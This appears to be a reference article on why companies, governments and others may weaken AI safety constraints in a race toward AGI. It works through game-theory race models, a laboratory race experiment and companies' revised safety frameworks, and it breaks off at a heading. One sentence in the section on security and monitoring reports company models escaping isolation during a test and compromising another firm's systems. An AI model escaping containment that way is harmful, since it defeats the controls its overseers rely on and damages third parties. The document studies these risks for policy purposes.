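# Which actors have structural incentives to weaken AI safety constraints before AGI

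## What is a safety constraint, and when is a reason to weaken it structural?

A safety constraint is a limit, meant to prevent serious harm, on how people may build an AI system, how the system behaves or what its users may do with it. Some constraints come from a model's training, others from company policy, a contract or the law. Most have drawbacks. They can slow a release, use computing power, turn away paying customers and block harmless work. Companies, investors, armed forces, governments and individuals can therefore each gain from a looser constraint, even if they would all prefer that everyone kept it. Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It covers the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people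 at most intellectual work.

### Five kinds of constraint

Trained refusals and filters act on the model's answers. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests and usually add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation for harmful content as it happens. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has both. At launch, certain questions about cybersecurity and biology went to a different model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic says that no single layer is a perfect defence and it relies on the combination. Users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps, as the expert review *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes.

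A usage policy is a supplier's rules on what customers may do with its model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers, among other things, to design weapons, track people without their consent or break into computer systems without authorisation. The model may be able to do these things, so Anthropic relies on monitoring and the threat of a warning, slower access or a closed account to deter customers.

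A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do when they appear. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework requires stronger safeguards for a model at that level. Companies' frameworks vary a good deal in what they require. In the versions that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares, Meta's requires development to stop at the top risk level, while Nvidia's requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from an independent committee.

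Security and monitoring govern what happens inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes sandboxes (sealed computing environments) for models under research and close monitoring of models in internal use. Such measures can be expensive. OpenAI estimates a 20% compute cost for one new layer of monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Going without them can also cause harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts how the company's models, running with reduced safeguards during an internal cybersecurity test, got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

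Law is the only kind of constraint a developer cannot rewrite by itself. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to be open about their safety frameworks and report incidents, and the European Union's AI Act sets safety and transparency duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices align with both.

### Weakening without abolition

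A constraint can lose much of its force without any change to its text, for example when the people who apply it read it more narrowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that safety frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds that aviation and nuclear power use. Without such thresholds, the company that sells a model also judges whether it "substantially" increases the risk of misuse, which leaves room for reinterpretation.

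Delay is harder to spot because the written policy does not change. A developer may promise a safeguard without setting a date, or release a model before the safeguard is ready. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not define its requirements for the most dangerous levels of capability. It is reasonable to hold off on detailed rules for models that do not exist yet, but the delay weakens the constraint if the developer builds those models before it writes the rules.

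Constraints that depend on staff weaken when the staff leave or lose their budget. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders have trouble telling underfunding from an ordinary reorganisation, and the case should count as disputed. Companies can also add safety staff. Anthropic says that in the month before Fable 5's launch it moved employees across the company to double the number working on safeguards.

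Another route is to make the constraint conditional. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully rise. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the provision. A promise that depends on what rivals do is a competitor-contingent commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also includes commitments related to competitors, in an appendix.

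Finally, a supplier can waive a rule for customers it chooses. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, as it stood in late 2025, let carefully selected government bodies use some models for foreign intelligence analysis, but kept the bans on weapons design, domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations. Anthropic weighed factors such as the agency's legal powers and how much independent and democratic oversight it faced. Security professionals and life scientists can also apply to Anthropic for adjusted safeguards. This may well be good safety policy, since people who defend computer systems need many of the same skills as people who attack them.

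### Structural incentives and other causes

A structural incentive is a reason to act that comes from an actor's position (its rivals, funding, mission or legal duties) and that almost anyone in that position would have. As a rough test, an incentive is structural if a new leader with different values would face the same pressure.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, drew this distinction for AI policy. People who worry about misuse want to stop a malicious individual, and people who worry about accidents want a more competent or cautious engineer. Both hope to reduce risk by changing one agent, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that in many situations such a change would leave the risk much the same. They write that it may be more useful to ask why a slope became so steep than what set off the avalanche.

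Their best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the brake off. Commentators had at first blamed the car's vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Nobody wanted anyone hurt. More or better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

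Structural incentives differ from both malice and carelessness. A malicious actor wants the harm or pursues a plan that requires it, while a careless actor usually gains nothing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a mistake at OpenAI, where researchers accidentally flipped a sign in the function that rewarded a version of GPT-2 during training. The model learned to write the most offensive text it could, and the researchers noticed only afterwards because they had been asleep. The paper also describes corporate indifference, where a company knows of a harm and goes ahead. Ford calculated that lawsuits over the Pinto's exploding fuel tank would cost less than a recall. Its incentive was structural because any carmaker with the same costs and legal exposure would have faced the same calculation, but the choice was still Ford's. Calling an incentive structural explains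 why a choice was tempting, but does not excuse the choice or mean it was inevitable.

Companies sometimes give structural reasons themselves. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's main justification for rewriting its safety framework in February 2026 was that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. Such a reason may be sincere, self-serving or both, and pressure, haste and conviction are hard to separate in most real decisions.

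Honest disagreement about whether a constraint is useful can look exactly like self-interest from outside. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with covert limits on its use for AI research, and researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company soon reversed the policy. The reversal alone does not show whether Anthropic dropped a safeguard because customers complained or corrected a rule that misled users and got in the way of legitimate work.

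Removing a constraint that does no good does not reduce safety. After Fable 5's launch, Anthropic redrew the boundary of the model's biology classifier and retrained it. The company says the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research content but blocks many fewer harmless requests, so it may protect just as well as the old one. Anyone who says that a change has weakened safety therefore has to show that it makes harm more likely, ideally with tests from before and after, and account for whatever the developer put in the old rule's place. Such evidence is often missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence on how well companies' risk management works in practice, so developers and their critics can rarely prove whether a discarded rule did any good.

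### Who bears the harm

An actor may gain from a change that leaves society as a whole worse off, usually because of an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who acts. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, illustrate this with a recall of Volkswagen cars over a possible brake fault. A failure could have injured pedestrians and other drivers, who could not have protected themselves by buying a safer car. In AI, the people harmed in this way include those whose faces appear in fake intimate images. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) extends the point to catastrophic risk, arguing that firms capture the gains from frontier development while the costs of a possible catastrophe are not priced into their decisions to release and scale models.

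The inequality below is this reference's own device for keeping such costs and benefits apart. It is bookkeeping, with invented numbers, and estimates nothing about any real company. An actor gains by weakening a constraint when

**B + R > s·Δp·H + q·F**

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B + R | Direct benefit (B) plus the value of not losing ground to rivals (R) | 10 |
| s | Share of the harm that the actor itself bears | 0.3 |
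| Δp | Added probability of harm | 2% |
| H | Total harm if it happens | 1,000 |
| q·F | Chance of being caught (q) times the penalty (F) | 1 |

The actor's share of the expected harm is 0.3 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 6. Adding the expected penalty of 1 brings its expected loss to 7. It gains 10, so it comes out 3 ahead. The expected harm to everyone is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, of which 14 falls on other people. The total expected harm is twice the actor's gain, and society as a whole gains less than the actor does, since much of R is business that would otherwise have gone to a rival.

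Small changes to the numbers alter the decision. If the actor bore all the harm itself, its loss would be 21 and it would keep the constraint, as it would for any s above 0.45. Or suppose the 10 consists of a direct benefit of 4 and a competitive benefit of 6. Without rivals, the actor would compare 4 with 7 and keep the constraint. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some experimental support for treating R as a separate term. Participants who lagged behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, which suggests that competition changes whether a risk is worth taking, apart from any error about its size.

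*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) includes a term closely related to s in its model of firms that deploy AI and may suffer security breaches. In the model, the expected damage to society is (1 + e)·p·L, where p·L is the firm's own expected loss and e is what outsiders lose for each unit the firm loses. The firm's share of the damage is then 1/(1 + e), so if its share is 0.3, outsiders lose about 2.3 times as much as the firm.

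Honest disagreement is mostly about Δp. A developer that believes a filter does nothing sets Δp at zero, and if it is right, dropping the filter harms nobody. Structural incentives come from the other terms, which depend more on markets, laws and rivals than on anyone's character. The penalty term is often small for AI because harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice and several firms share responsibility for the finished product. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) proposes raising it by having developers post capital that they forfeit if they deploy AGI without independent safety certification. The penalty would apply before any catastrophe, which seems wise because a fine is little use afterward.

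Competition does not always favour weaker constraints. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses firms that build products on top of a language model and compete for customers. In its model, these firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The company that supplies the language model may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value that its safety work creates. B can therefore be negative for some firms, because their products sell worse when they are less safe.

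### Why the period before AGI matters

Definitions of AGI differ in what they measure. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a scale that grades systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. People who agree on what current models can do may therefore disagree on whether AGI is far off, close or already here.

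Many people believe that reaching AGI first would be worth a great deal, however AGI is defined. Grey and Segerie describe AI development as increasingly like a winner-take-all contest, in which the leader captures market share, talent and data and sets industry standards. Askell and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that latecomers can often copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that the race may have no finishing line, only a continuing effort to stay ahead. A weak advantage from being first would put less pressure on developers to cut corners. But each developer acts on its own estimate of R, so overestimating the prize affects its behaviour in the same way as a prize that large would.

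The timing is also uncertain, and forecasters have a poor record. Grey and Segerie report that in a 2021 contest, professional forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on a test of competition mathematics by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%. A developer that does not know whether the decisive period is months or many years away cannot tell how far a three-month delay for safety testing would set it back, and may treat every delay as fatal. The uncertainty is also a reason to put safeguards in place early, in case they are needed sooner than planned.

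Executives, legislators, officials and large customers still decide which constraints apply, and can drop a rule today and restore it next year. That may become harder. The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology is easiest to steer when its effects are least understood, and by the time they are clear, it is too embedded to change easily. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) considers a more extreme version, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they can no longer contest or replace the systems in practice, though it stresses that delegation alone does not prove such an outcome. Some developers want governments to act while the choice is still open. OpenAI's policy paper calls for collective action among frontier developers and government interventions that "shift incentives", so that safety keeps pace with capabilities.

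## Why would a developer that wants safety cut it in a race?

A call for collective action makes sense only if developers are doing something they would rather not do. Some of their leaders have said they are in this position. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange as the starting point for a mathematical model.

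The problem is usually called a race to the bottom, in which each competitor lowers its standards because the others have done so or may do so. Economists study it with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In their models, a developer can understand the danger, prefer to be careful and still cut safety, but only under certain conditions, some of which may not hold for AI.

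### How a close rival limits the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first, so adding safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety has no effect on the outcome.

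A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster, whoever wins. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and measures how much the team minds a rival's success. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A team with no rivals would choose full safety, because its expected payoff would be s.

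Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower can accept defeat, in which case it expects s(1 − e). Or it can undercut the leader. To get the higher score it must set its own safety just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then just below s − Δ as well. Undercutting pays when

**s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.**

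To stay in front, the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. It has no reason to choose a lower level, since that would only reduce its own payoff.

The table works this out for a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity e | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff if it accepts defeat | Follower's payoff if it undercuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | just under 0.8 |
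| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 | just under 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |

These values match the formula Armstrong and colleagues give for the top team. The researchers suggest that teams might reach such a point in small steps. With e = 0.5, suppose the leader begins at full safety. The follower can win by setting its safety just below 0.8, which gives it a payoff of almost 0.8 instead of the 0.5 it would get by losing. The leader trims its safety slightly to get back in front, the follower trims again, and they continue until the leader is at 0.4 and the follower is at 0.2, where the follower gains nothing from another cut.

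Both teams are worse off as a result. The leader's expected payoff has dropped from 1 to 0.4. The follower has still lost the race and has an expected payoff of 0.2, compared with 0.5 if it had let a fully safe leader win. This happened even though both teams judged the danger correctly, because the follower could not commit to staying behind and the leader knew that.

### More rivals and more information

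Armstrong and colleagues calculate the overall risk by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides who wins, and reducing safety adds little to a team's chances. When μ is close to zero, a small cut in safety can decide the race, and the teams take no precautions.

Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1.

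| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk mainly by narrowing the gap between the best team and the second best. That gap averages μ/(n + 1) for n teams, so here it shrinks from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, a larger field can be slightly safer. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five, because only weak teams take risks and they seldom win in a large field.

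Knowing more about the teams' capabilities can make a race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability can only guess how much a small cut in safety would improve its chance of winning, and the average improvement may not be worth the danger. A team that knows a rival is right behind it has a much stronger reason to cut. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information. In their model, total ignorance is never riskier than the alternatives, but full information is sometimes safer than partial information. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 50% if the teams know nothing, 78% if each knows only its own capability and 67% if everyone knows everything.

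The direction of these effects is more useful than the percentages, which are not forecasts because nobody can measure a real company's enmity or lead in the model's units. Later work with different assumptions partly supports that direction. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting the industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. The paper's own model divides the incentive to race into discounting of the future, the hazard a firm creates for others, and the contest for the prize. Only the contest involves beating rivals, so a firm that cares little about the distant future or ignores other people's losses may go too fast even when it has no wish to win.

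### When it pays to cooperate on safety

Askell and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, ask how companies could escape a race to the bottom. They define cooperating as keeping investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, and defecting as failing to do so. Companies that cooperate can still compete as hard as they like on research and products.

Each company has four possible payoffs. It gets *a* if both companies cooperate and *b* if it cooperates while its rival defects. It gets *c* if it defects while its rival cooperates, and *d* if both defect. If it believes that its rival will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is the better choice when

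**p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d.**

Anything that raises the expected value of cooperating or lowers the expected value of defecting makes cooperation more likely. Askell and colleagues list five such factors: more trust that the rival will cooperate, a larger gain from mutual cooperation, a smaller loss from being the only one to cooperate, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a worse outcome when everyone defects.

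The factors interact, as some invented payoffs show. Suppose each company gets *a* = 3 if both cooperate and *d* = 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets *c* = 4 and the other gets *b* = 0. Defecting is then better by 1 whatever the rival does, so both companies defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3. Trust doesn't help, because a company would defect even if it were certain that its rival would cooperate. Now suppose customers punish a company that is visibly less safe than its rival, which lowers *c* to 2. A company will then cooperate if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If the law instead fines every defector 2, which lowers *c* to 2 and *d* to −1, a company does better by cooperating even if it expects its rival to defect.

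Drug companies gain a lot from being first to market, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make the companies pay for more of the harm they cause. They expect these forces to be weaker in AI, because buyers and regulators cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm falls on third parties.

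Companies can try to set up such penalties themselves. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, inspects American nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them. Experts generally think it has worked better than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry. Askell and colleagues suggest that government backing may explain the difference, since the nuclear regulator can monitor the institute's programme and impose meaningful penalties.

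Repeated dealings also make cooperation easier, because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later. This is somewhat reassuring for AI, where the same few firms release models again and again. But if progress became so fast that one release could settle the contest, rivals would have no later chance to retaliate. Askell and colleagues also admit that real cooperation comes in degrees, and a company may be unable to tell whether its rival has broken an agreement or merely interpreted it differently.

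### When unsafe development spreads although everyone loses

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) calculates how dangerous unsafe development must be before it becomes a collective problem. In its model, developers must complete a fixed number of steps to win a large prize. Safe developers pay a cost at each step. Unsafe developers avoid that cost and move faster, but risk losing all their gains in a disaster. A developer that is unsafe half the time faces half the risk of one that is always unsafe.

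The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which a simulated population tries out strategies and tends to copy whichever ones earn the most, so it doesn't assume that developers calculate their best move. Some developers always play safe, some never do, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

Suppose the prize is near and worth far more than any income along the way, and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development. If the risk of disaster is 60%, the payoffs are roughly as follows, where 1 is the value of winning the whole prize at the safe speed.

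| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Two safe developers share the prize and get 0.5 each. If only one is unsafe, it wins the whole prize 1.5 times as fast and keeps it 40% of the time, which is worth 0.6, while the safe developer gets nothing. If both are unsafe, each gets 0.3. Each developer therefore does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, even though both would get more if both were safe.

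The result depends on the risk. With v for the speed of unsafe development relative to safe development, Han and colleagues find two thresholds:

- Developers are collectively better off if they are all safe when the risk is above 1 − 1/v, which is 33% for v = 1.5.
- The safe strategies spread through the population when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3v), which is 78% for v = 1.5.

When the risk from unsafe development is between 33% and 78%, developers end up choosing it even though it leaves them worse off. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. Above it, the danger is great enough that developers choose safety without outside pressure. Below it, they are all better off taking the risk, so a rule against it would do them more harm than good.

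Once the risk passes about 67%, in the upper part of the dilemma zone, a developer does better by playing safe if its rival is certain to do the same. Developers who trusted each other could therefore stay safe there, as in the example with customer pressure. Unsafe play still spreads in the model because it does better on average against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

With more than two teams, the dilemma zone grows and the zone in which safety prevails without intervention disappears. A larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, who then beats all the others. Adding teams usually increases the danger in *Racing to the Precipice* too, although the two models have little else in common.

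The conclusion that rules do harm at low risk depends on the model's definition of social welfare as the average payoff of the simulated developers. Han and colleagues also study disasters that hurt the other racers and find much the same zones when the prize is near, but the average still leaves out losses to the public. If a disaster would hurt the public as well, the risk at which everyone is better off with safe development must be lower than 33%, perhaps far lower, and the dilemma zone would be wider than the model suggests.

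### What people did in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han turned this kind of model into a game for real people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers. Of these, 340 completed the experiment, and the main analysis covers 338. Each participant played a company in a technology race against one randomly chosen rival.

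In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, with 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so neither player could plan a last move. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

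At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it, while a player who finished behind faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the maximum risk for the player's group, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. Someone in the 60% group who had played Unsafe in half of the rounds therefore faced a 30% risk.

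Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. If both always chose Unsafe, they could each expect about 61 points when the maximum risk was 10%, 27 when it was 60% and 7 when it was 90%. Mutual safety was therefore much better for both players in the two riskier versions, but slightly worse in the mildest one.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. People chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict Unsafe play.

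The researchers added the 10% group later, after the first results did not match their original model. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. (One caption in the paper reverses the direction of this difference, but the averages are clear.) The difference is only just significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The groups also differed in other ways. About 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In the regressions, which adjust for nationality, age, sex and risk preference, the effect of maximum risk is no longer significant.

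After these null results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The strongest was that players were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The odds were about 2.4 times as high in one of the simpler regressions. In the two fullest regressions, they were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high for a player who had just played Safe and was in an average position in the race. This pattern would fit a race to the bottom, in which one player's cut prompts the other's. But the evidence is less secure in the type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance, where the rival's last move falls just short of significance (p = 0.057) and the player's own last move is the stronger predictor.

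The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker still. In the simpler regressions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe. The expected pattern appears only when the analysis lets the effect of position depend on both players' previous moves. Even then, it applies when both had just played Safe, and it is significant in one version (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect of being ahead has the opposite sign.

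The paper's title therefore claims too much. "Drives" implies causation, but Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are associations, because each move depends on everything that came before it. A title about copying an unsafe rival would have fitted the results better. The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show how much risk people would have taken alone. It does show that people often chose the dangerous option even when the expected cost was high, and that their willingness to gamble did not explain this. This modestly supports the view that the situation matters more than the player's personality.

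Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game in races with two to five players. They found no strategy that all of the models used, and adding players had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score or miscalculated the payoffs, and their choices could change when the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory. For now, such simulations are poor evidence of what companies would do, or of whether extra competitors make a race more dangerous.

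### Rivals who can watch each other and slow down

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team makes only one choice before the race ends. Real developers can change course when they see what a rival is doing, and two models from 2026 allow for this.

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms push a technology forward until they decide to stop for good. Going further raises profits but may set off a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever. A firm whose rival has already stopped weighs the growth in its profits against the risk of disaster. If another year of development would raise its profits by 10% but carry a 15% risk of disaster, it is better off stopping too. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, then once the technology has reached this point, either can stop knowing that its rival will have no reason to go on alone. The race therefore ends, though it may run further than a single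 firm would have taken it.

The outlook is much worse when firms cannot observe each other quickly and reliably. If a firm learns of its rival's decision only after a long delay, both may race forever, in which case a disaster is certain eventually. The same happens if each firm thinks it too likely that the other is a fanatic who will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh also find a range of moderate trust in which somewhat better monitoring does harm, because a firm then loses little by waiting and prefers to let the other stop first. An immediate stop becomes stable again only when monitoring is faster still.

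In the second model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can speed up and slow down as often as they like. Safety research advances at a steady speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster becomes possible whenever the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research. The firms can race at full speed or move only as fast as safety research does.

The outcome depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two cutoffs. α measures how much a firm's profit rises with its own progress, and β measures how much that profit falls with its rival's progress.

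| Hazard of racing | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Firms race, and lasting restraint by both is not stable |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing is stable |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not |

The first cutoff is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race, and the second is the extra profit growth a firm gets from its own extra progress alone. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9 in which both firms would be better off pacing. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing, so it races.

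The cutoffs are (1 − g)β apart. If a rival's progress didn't reduce a firm's profits, the cutoffs would be equal and the firms would never be stuck in a race that both wanted to leave. Enmity plays the same role in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams with no enmity (e = 0) never cut safety.

Mutual restraint is thus possible between firms that care only about profit, even without a government to enforce it. But they want it only when the risk is fairly high, and they count only the profits they would lose themselves. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also considered society's losses.

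Secrecy makes restraint harder. When rivals can see a model only after its release, a firm can break an agreement and race in private for the length of the delay, L, gaining a lead of L(1 − g) by the time anyone notices. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten it by letting outside evaluators such as METR, a research group that tests advanced models, follow their internal progress.

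This is consistent with the curse of too much information because the two results concern different kinds of knowledge. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are before making a single, final choice, so a leader can learn that someone is close behind but cannot respond to what that rival does next. In the later models, a firm can slow down when it sees its rival do so. A developer that publishes only its test scores may therefore make a race worse, while one that lets rivals check its safeguards and its pace gives them a reason to hold back. But observation alone is not enough. Participants in the laboratory race could see their rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk after every round, and they still chose Unsafe more than half of the time.

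### What changes when the assumptions do

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. If it instead reduces speed by k units, a team's score is c − k·s, and by the same reasoning as before, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/(k·e). With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, halving k from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8, as much as doubling its lead would. If safety doesn't slow a team down, or helps it win, the leader chooses full safety however close its rival is. Developing safeguards that slow teams less may also be easier than lengthening the leader's lead.

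Safety can help a company win if customers will pay for it. Tsoy's model assumes they will, and in it competition leads firms that build on a language model to invest more in safety. That assumption probably fits some constraints better than others. A bank has good reason to pay for a model that does not leak its data or invent figures. It gains much less from a filter that stops a stranger from getting help with a biological weapon, and may resent the filter for blocking harmless requests. Competition is therefore most likely to weaken the constraints that protect outsiders.

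The size of the prize matters as much as the cost of safety. All these models reward a firm for being ahead, but they differ in how much it gains by winning the race. When Han and colleagues move the prize into the distant future, regular income from products becomes more important than winning, and safe strategies dominate at levels of risk where unsafe ones did before. In some conditions, developers then become more cautious than is good for them as a group. A company that expects to sell AI for decades therefore has less reason to cut safety than one that expects a final winner within two years, even if both face the same rivals and have the same technology.

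The models also differ on whom a disaster hurts. Armstrong and colleagues assume that it is equally bad for every team. In the laboratory race, it could hit only a winner. At a maximum risk of 90%, the best strategy in the researchers' simplified version of the game was to start Safe and then copy the rival, because a player who stayed half a step behind an Unsafe rival could never suffer a setback. Real companies could not count on that protection if a rival's system caused a catastrophe.

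In a one-shot race, the prospect of a shared disaster can make developers less careful. If the lead is still 0.2 and enmity 0.5, but a disaster ruins only the winner and the loser gets 0.5 either way, the follower will undercut only if it expects more than 0.5 from winning. The leader can then keep its safety at 0.7, up from 0.4. When a disaster would hurt everyone, losing to a careless leader gives the follower little protection, so it may as well take the risk itself. Developers sometimes reason this way when they say that a dangerous technology is better in their hands than in a rival's. Shared danger becomes a reason for restraint only when firms can see and respond to each other's moves, as in the models of Fudenberg and Koh.

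A long lead should make safety easier. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader whose advantage is at least as large as its enmity can choose full safety, because the follower would have to give up too much to catch it. Askell and colleagues likewise expect cooperation to be hardest when the front-runners are close together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds that a leader can be far ahead of both its rival and safety research. If safety is only a little way behind, the leader may pause until it catches up. If safety is far behind, the leader keeps racing, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and the danger would continue in the meantime. A lead gives a developer time for safety work, but using that time to extend the lead may be more profitable.

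## How have AI companies changed their own safety commitments?

A developer that expects to be tempted to weaken its safety constraints can promise in advance to stop whenever its safeguards fall behind its models. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026. By then, OpenAI had reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival took less care. Both companies published their new wording and explained their reasons, so outsiders can follow many of the changes clause by clause.

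### Anthropic's original promise

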